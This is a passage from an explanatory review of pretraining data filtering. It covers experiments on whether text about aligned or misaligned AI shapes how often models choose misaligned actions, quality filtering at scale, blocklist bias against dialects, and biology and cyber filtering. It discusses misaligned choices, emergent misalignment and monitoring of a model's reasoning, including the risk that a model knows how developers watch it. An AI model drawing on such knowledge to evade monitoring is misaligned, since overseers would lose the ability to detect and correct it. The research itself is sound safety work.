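The later training used about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. It changed the models' behaviour but did not erase the differences from pretraining. The model trained on good examples throughout still made misaligned choices less than a third as often as the unfiltered one. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions, and their rates of misaligned choices stayed about the same.

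The model trained on the bad examples throughout pretraining unexpectedly ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one, at 26.8% compared with 41.0%. Tice and colleagues mention Li and colleagues' finding as a possible explanation, since a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour may be easier to correct. But the model trained on them only at the end remained worse than the unfiltered one, so timing seems to matter, and nobody has a tested explanation for this.

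Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data is known to make models misaligned more generally, and the good examples did not prevent this. All the models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations.

The experiment's figures are hard to apply to commercial models for several reasons. The safety examples in later training mostly concerned misuse and toxic language, and special pretraining might help less if a developer trained directly against deception and power-seeking. OLMo 3, an open model of about the same size that had not trained on the synthetic documents, chose misaligned actions 13.6% of the time on the same test, a rate nearly as low as those of the best models in the table. The researchers also trained each model only once and did not use reinforcement learning, which is now common.

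The good examples were also closely related to the test. When the researchers instead used nearly 900 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the results were much worse. The effect did extend to the textbook questions, which covered situations without matching documents, but these were still choices between two written actions. A model might choose well on such a test but behave differently when it has tools and a long task.

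### Whether to filter text about AI

Adding examples avoids some of the problems with the 2023 proposal. A model can learn how AI systems work and how researchers study their risks, which it needs to help with safety research, and also learn to behave well. Tice and colleagues consider the extra benefit of filtering too small to justify the work and the loss of useful text. The 2023 post seems to have been right that filtering reduces performance only slightly, at least at this model size. The filtered model averaged 48% on seven general tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one.

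However, the experiment did not test the post's main argument. Its questions measure which action a model chooses, not whether it could carry out that action without being caught. Good examples would not remove a model's knowledge of how developers monitor it. Tice and colleagues therefore still see a use for filtering out detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, and suggest combining this filtering with good examples.

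Authors could also keep sensitive ideas off the internet, as the post *consider keeping your threat models private* recommends. Developers would not have to filter anything, but researchers outside the leading groups would have less information about the risks those groups consider most serious. The post also notes that an earlier experiment needed a very large amount of text to produce its main effect. Tice and colleagues also needed a very large amount, about 2,800 documents for each article question, so a few essays about deceptive AI are unlikely to have an effect of that size.

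### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI risks, concludes that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly finds that removing an entire field of science can give lasting protection, but that removing toxic text, or a niche scientific topic such as the viruses left out of Evo 2, does not.

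The toxicity experiments fit this conclusion if the developer plans to correct the model later. Longpre and colleagues' filters reduced toxic output, by nearly a third at the strictest setting, so filtering can help against a behaviour. But Li and colleagues produced less toxic models when they added toxic text to the training data and then corrected the model than when they trained on clean text and then corrected it.

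The result for text about AI is harder to reconcile with this conclusion. Removing that text lowered misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions, and a gap of nearly 10 points remained after later training. But the filter removed most discussion of AI, including neutral articles about machine learning, rather than targeting a narrow behaviour. It could do this because the subject has its own vocabulary. This suggests that a filter can change a behaviour when the relevant text is concentrated in a subject the filter can recognise.

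Filtering can only prevent a model from learning something. The aim of filtering out dangerous biology is a model that scores close to guessing on questions about it, but a model that guessed on Tice and colleagues' questions would choose the misaligned action half the time.

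## What restriction costs in accuracy

Filtering can make a model worse at everything, because less text remains to learn from, or worse only on the subjects, or for the people, that the deleted text was about. Tests of general ability detect the first kind of loss well, but they can miss a severe loss that affects a small part of the text.

### When unfiltered text wins

Developers usually filter web pages for quality as well as for safety, deleting spam and garbled text because a model seems to learn more from well-written pages. In 2026, researchers tested whether this is still true as computing power grows. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on raw and filtered samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

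The researchers compared the smallest raw sample, which had 670 million tokens, with five filtered versions of it. The DCLM-Baseline filter keeps only about 2% of the text, which left about 13 million tokens. RefinedWeb left fewer than 100 million, and some of the other filters removed less. Small models and short training runs did better with filtered text, but the raw sample gave the best results with enough parameters and training steps.

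With enough training, a model with 1 billion parameters did better on raw text than on text filtered by RefinedWeb. The table shows how much training this took for each sample size.

| Size of raw sample (tokens) | Passes through the sample | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million | about 1 | about 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | about 3 | about 6 billion |
| 10 billion | about 10 | about 100 billion |

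With a sample 15 times as large, it took about 150 times as much training for the model trained on raw text to overtake the one trained on filtered text. This is probably because a larger sample also leaves more good text after filtering, so the filtered model runs short of new material later. Larger models needed fewer passes through the data before raw text did better. An 80-million-parameter model eventually did better on the raw version of the smallest sample, but on the 10-billion-token sample the filtered text gave better results however long training lasted.

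The researchers gave DCLM-Baseline 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had left, to check whether it had lost only because 13 million were too few to train on. The raw sample and the looser filters still won when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. Three sets of easy test questions showed roughly the same trends, with more noise.

The researchers also deliberately made the data worse, adding documents of random text in one test and documents with shuffled words in another. The additions did little harm to models with enough parameters and training. A model with 330 million parameters even predicted ordinary web text better after the researchers added shuffled documents totaling twice the size of the original sample. Shuffled documents may help because they still show which words occur together, such as "lava" and "ash" on a page about volcanoes. The advantage disappeared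 for the first token of a document, where the model cannot tell whether the rest will be shuffled.

### Why large models tolerate bad text

A small mathematical model suggests why size matters. Suppose the training data mix several tasks whose inputs never overlap, and a linear model can learn at most r independent patterns. Its lowest possible error is

Σ σⱼ² + noise, summed over every pattern j after the r strongest

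where σⱼ is the strength of pattern j, which depends partly on how often its task occurs. Take three patterns of strength 3, 2 and 1, and let the second come from spam. A model with room for two patterns learns the strongest useful one and the spam, and misses the weaker useful one. Filtering out the spam makes room for it. A model with room for three learns everything either way, so it gains nothing from the filter. This explains why a large model can tolerate bad text, but not why bad text sometimes helps.

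False text can still do harm. A model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital. The researchers describe this with a second simple model, which answers a question by letting similar training documents vote. Let P be the share of votes for the right answer before filtering, a the share of those votes that the filter keeps, and b the share of wrong votes that it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss by

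−log( P + (1 − P) · b / a )

A filter lowers the loss only if it keeps a smaller share of the documents that contradict the right answer than of those that support it. To estimate P, the share of documents that support the right answer, the researchers searched Common Crawl for documents related to test questions and had a language model judge them. For medical genetics, they found on average 2.80 supporting documents and 0.23 contradicting ones per question, so P is about 0.92. A filter that keeps half of the supporting documents and a tenth of the contradicting ones would then lower the loss by only 0.06 nats, compared with 0.51 if P were 0.5. A very strict filter that kept 1% of the supporting documents and 2% of the contradicting ones would raise the loss by 0.07 nats.

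The same formula describes how a safety filter affects accuracy in related subjects. The filter is meant to delete documents that correctly answer dangerous questions. If it also deletes documents that answer harmless genetics questions, accuracy falls on those questions too.

### How far the result reaches

The researchers estimated how much computation it would take for raw text to give better results on all of Common Crawl, which they put at 240 trillion tokens. They extrapolated from their measurements assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the data, and both methods gave about 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps). They cite an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest current pretraining runs and a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

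Both methods give a total of 10³⁰ FLOP, but for very different models. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the first method implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters that goes through the data about 40 times, and the second implies one with about 170 trillion parameters. The forecast also extrapolates from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the full archive. The figure is best read as a sign that quality filters will remain useful for some years, which the researchers also expect wherever computing power is scarce. They did not test what happens after later training stages, or with architectures that use only part of the network for each token.

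This result is evidence against assuming that wrongly deleted pages are worthless because they look like poor text. It doesn't show that removing one hazardous subject makes a model worse at everything else, because all five filters selected for quality and the main measure was loss on general text. A filter that discards 98% of the text is also much more restrictive than the blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues, which deleted 8% to 9% of documents with little change in general scores.

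### Why the best threshold depends on compute

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, had already found that the right amount of filtering depends on how long the model is trained. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a pool of 128 million pairs. One filter used the method behind LAION, a public image collection, and kept the 10% of pairs whose image and caption matched best.

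When training covered 128 million pairs in total, counting repeats, this filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million pairs, the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, while the model trained on unfiltered data had seen each pair three to four times.

Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal by assuming that an example loses value each time the model sees it. If its initial value is b, its value after k earlier viewings is

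b · (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of viewings that halves it. Suppose a good pair is initially worth three times as much as a poor one, and τ is 5. After eight viewings, the good pair is worth slightly less than a poor pair the model has never seen. A developer who can afford only a few passes should filter strictly, and one who can afford many should also admit weaker data.

Their other experiments fit this account. When models processed 32 million pairs during training, keeping the best 10–20% of the pool worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. At 640 million pairs, the order reversed. The point at which it reverses probably differs for other datasets. Goyal and colleagues note that a larger pool could delay the reversal considerably, and that developers rarely train language models on the same text more than three or four times.

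Repetition matters much less for a filter that removes a single subject. A developer who deletes 9% of the text needs about 1.1 passes through the rest to reach the original number of tokens, compared with ten passes after deleting 90%.

### Whose text a blocklist deletes

A filter can do most of its harm to a small group. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a web-text dataset whose creators had deleted every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally made to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. The filter removed 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), which held 21% of the tokens. The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, since a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

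The researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics.

They then estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places the tweets came from.

| Dialect assigned to the document | Share removed by the blocklist (%) |
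|---|---|
| African American English | 42 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32 |
| White-aligned English | 6.2 |
| Other | 7.2 |

After filtering, only 0.07% of the documents were in African American English. The removal rates imply that the share was about 0.11% before the blocklist, so these documents were already rare and the blocklist made them rarer. A dialect model trained on tweets may misjudge web pages, but its errors would have to be large to explain the gap between removal rates of 42% and 6%.

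Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than those that mentioned any other identity the researchers checked. They read 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". In this sample, 22% of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these discussed same-sex marriage. Most of the sample contained the kind of content the list targeted, but a better filter could have kept the rest.

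Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists to filter web text. They expect models trained on the filtered text to work poorly for the people whose writing is missing, but they didn't train any models to measure this. A general test would probably not reveal the problem. If a dialect makes up 0.1% of the test text and the model's loss on it rises by one nat, the average loss rises by only 0.001 nats. To detect the problem, a developer has to test the dialect separately, much as measuring worst-group accuracy revealed the knee X-rays that a classifier got wrong.

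### What a biologist loses

Even a filter that makes no mistakes in removing dangerous biology from the training data will make a model less accurate on legitimate questions, because some of what it removes is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for both harmful and beneficial ends. For example, someone developing a vaccine needs much of the knowledge that someone building a weapon would want.

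*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* counts poorer predictions about viral proteins as a success for the filter, but they make the model less useful to virologists. The filtered models predicted the effects of mutations less accurately. They were also worse at predicting which parts of a viral protein touch when it folds, if those parts are far apart in its sequence. Precision on this second task fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 at 3 billion. For non-viral proteins, it rose by 0.6 points at the largest size.

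With language models, harmful and useful subjects are harder to separate. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company decided to rely on classifiers that screen for dangerous use rather than on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only information directly about these weapons had relatively small effects on what models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and going further would probably have meant removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry. He wasn't convinced that the lower risk would be worth the loss to science. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. He said the balance might be different for subjects with little beneficial use, or for papers on how developers keep AI systems under control.

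Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, posted this explanation on a discussion forum, and Kyle O'Brien replied in a personal capacity. O'Brien welcomed the explanation but wanted more evidence before people changed their minds about filtering. He asked how much related knowledge the models had lost for a given reduction in danger, and whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages of filtering. He also asked whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether the tests resembled textbook questions or real tasks designed by experts.

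One of his questions is about replacing deleted documents with extra general biology text. His team had found that this prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic deleted text without replacing it, some of the accuracy loss Wei described may have been avoidable.

Wei's account is compatible with Anthropic's published experiment, in which Chen and colleagues lowered scores on harmful questions without a significant loss in chemistry or biology. Their filter removed only a third of the model's margin over guessing, which fits Wei's description of a small effect with a small loss of accuracy. The remaining disagreement is about how much accuracy would be lost by removing most of that margin, and neither Wei nor the experiment gives a figure. Another participant in the discussion wrote, without citing a source, that Anthropic had filtered Claude Opus 4's training data to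 keep the model below the level of biological risk that triggers stricter protections, but that the model did not end up clearly below it.

### A separate model for registered users

To avoid much of the conflict, O'Brien suggested an arrangement like the one Rathi and Radford proposed, with a filtered model for the public and a further-trained version only for trusted users, such as biologists, who had registered in advance. The public version would serve more than 99% of users. He guesses that it might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate, which would be enough for most people.

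Restoring withheld knowledge is inexpensive, which helps attackers but also makes the second version affordable. The proposal depends on O'Brien's assumptions that a fairly small number of scientists need the dangerous knowledge and that misuse would come from the general public. The proposal would offer little protection against a registered scientist with bad intentions or someone who stole the second version. A developer who publishes a model's parameters couldn't offer the second version this way.

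Another participant objected that even a perfectly filtered model could find the missing facts through a web search. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the model not to use those facts or monitor what it does, and a developer who could do either reliably wouldn't need the filter. O'Brien answers that open-weight models have no such protection. The objection is therefore strongest for models that a company runs on its own servers, and even there it depends on reliable monitoring.

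Cybersecurity presents the same difficulty, because defenders need to find the weaknesses that attackers exploit. O'Brien (2026) wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that it might be difficult to remove offensive knowledge without harming ordinary software engineering, though he had once thought the same about biology. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyber-related data from both pretraining and later reinforcement learning for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

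Moonshot reports that the model kept its general coding skills, but nobody has independently verified the results. Even by the company's own figures, the restricted model did better on the hacking test than its predecessor. The filter slowed the growth of its hacking ability but did not reverse it, and the report includes no score showing what defenders lost.

### A rule for setting the threshold

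A simple calculation shows how a developer might weigh these costs. It is an illustration, not a procedure that any developer is known to follow. Let p be the probability that a document is harmful, V the value lost by deleting a harmless document, and H the harm done by keeping a harmful one. Deleting the document has an expected cost of (1 − p)·V, and keeping it has an expected cost of p·H. Deletion is the better choice when

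p > V / (H + V)

If keeping a harmful document is 50 times as bad as losing a harmless one, then H = 50V and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the developer should delete a document even if it is 98% likely to be harmless. The threshold of 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used would follow from a ratio of about 94, and a threshold of 0.5 would mean that the two mistakes were equally bad.

V varies between documents. A page from a medical textbook might be worth five times as much as an average web page. H is then only ten times V, and the threshold rises to 9%. The results on quality filters suggest that V also depends on the model, because a large model with a long training run can learn from pages that would only hinder a small one.

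The rule also requires true probabilities, and a classifier's scores may differ from them. Suppose half of the documents used to train the classifier were harmful, compared with 1 in 200 on the web. A score of 2% then corresponds to a true probability of about 0.01%. A developer who used the score directly would delete far too much.

### When harms don't add up

The rule assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each document. This is wrong when several documents state the same fact. Suppose 100 pages state a dangerous fact and the filter catches each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all 100 is 0.6%, so the model will almost certainly see the fact, though perhaps too rarely to learn it well. The developer loses everything else on about 95 pages and may gain little. If only one page states the fact, deleting that page removes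 the fact completely, but the rule uses the same threshold in both cases.

The rule makes the opposite mistake with facts that are harmless alone but dangerous together. One page might describe a piece of equipment, another a common chemical and a third a temperature. Each has a p close to zero, so the rule keeps all three. In their hidden-city experiment, Treutlein and colleagues showed that training can combine such pieces, at least in an easy case. No threshold for single documents would prevent this. A commenter on O'Brien's post adds that the reasoning a model would need to reconstruct a weapon from general science also makes it useful elsewhere.

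In the protein experiments, removing proteins from human-infecting viruses deleted 0.11% of the training entries for a 650-million-parameter model and raised its loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives deleted 4.8%, or 42 times as many entries, but raised the loss by only 0.161 nats, about 1.6 times as much. This is partly because the narrow filter had already removed the retroviruses, which accounted for much of the effect. A developer who assumed that every deleted entry contributed equally would have greatly overestimated the additional loss from the broader filter.

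The value of a set of harmless documents isn't the sum of their individual values either. Removing one page on cell biology has almost no effect if thousands remain, but removing most of them could leave the model ignorant of the subject. It is better to compare whole filters than single documents, by training a model at each of several thresholds and testing it on the withheld domain, the neighbouring subjects and any dialects or groups whose text the filter might remove. A participant in the exchange with O'Brien estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, so a large company could afford several such trials. Maiwald and colleagues found that the extra effect of a broader filter grew with model size, so trials with very small models could be misleading.
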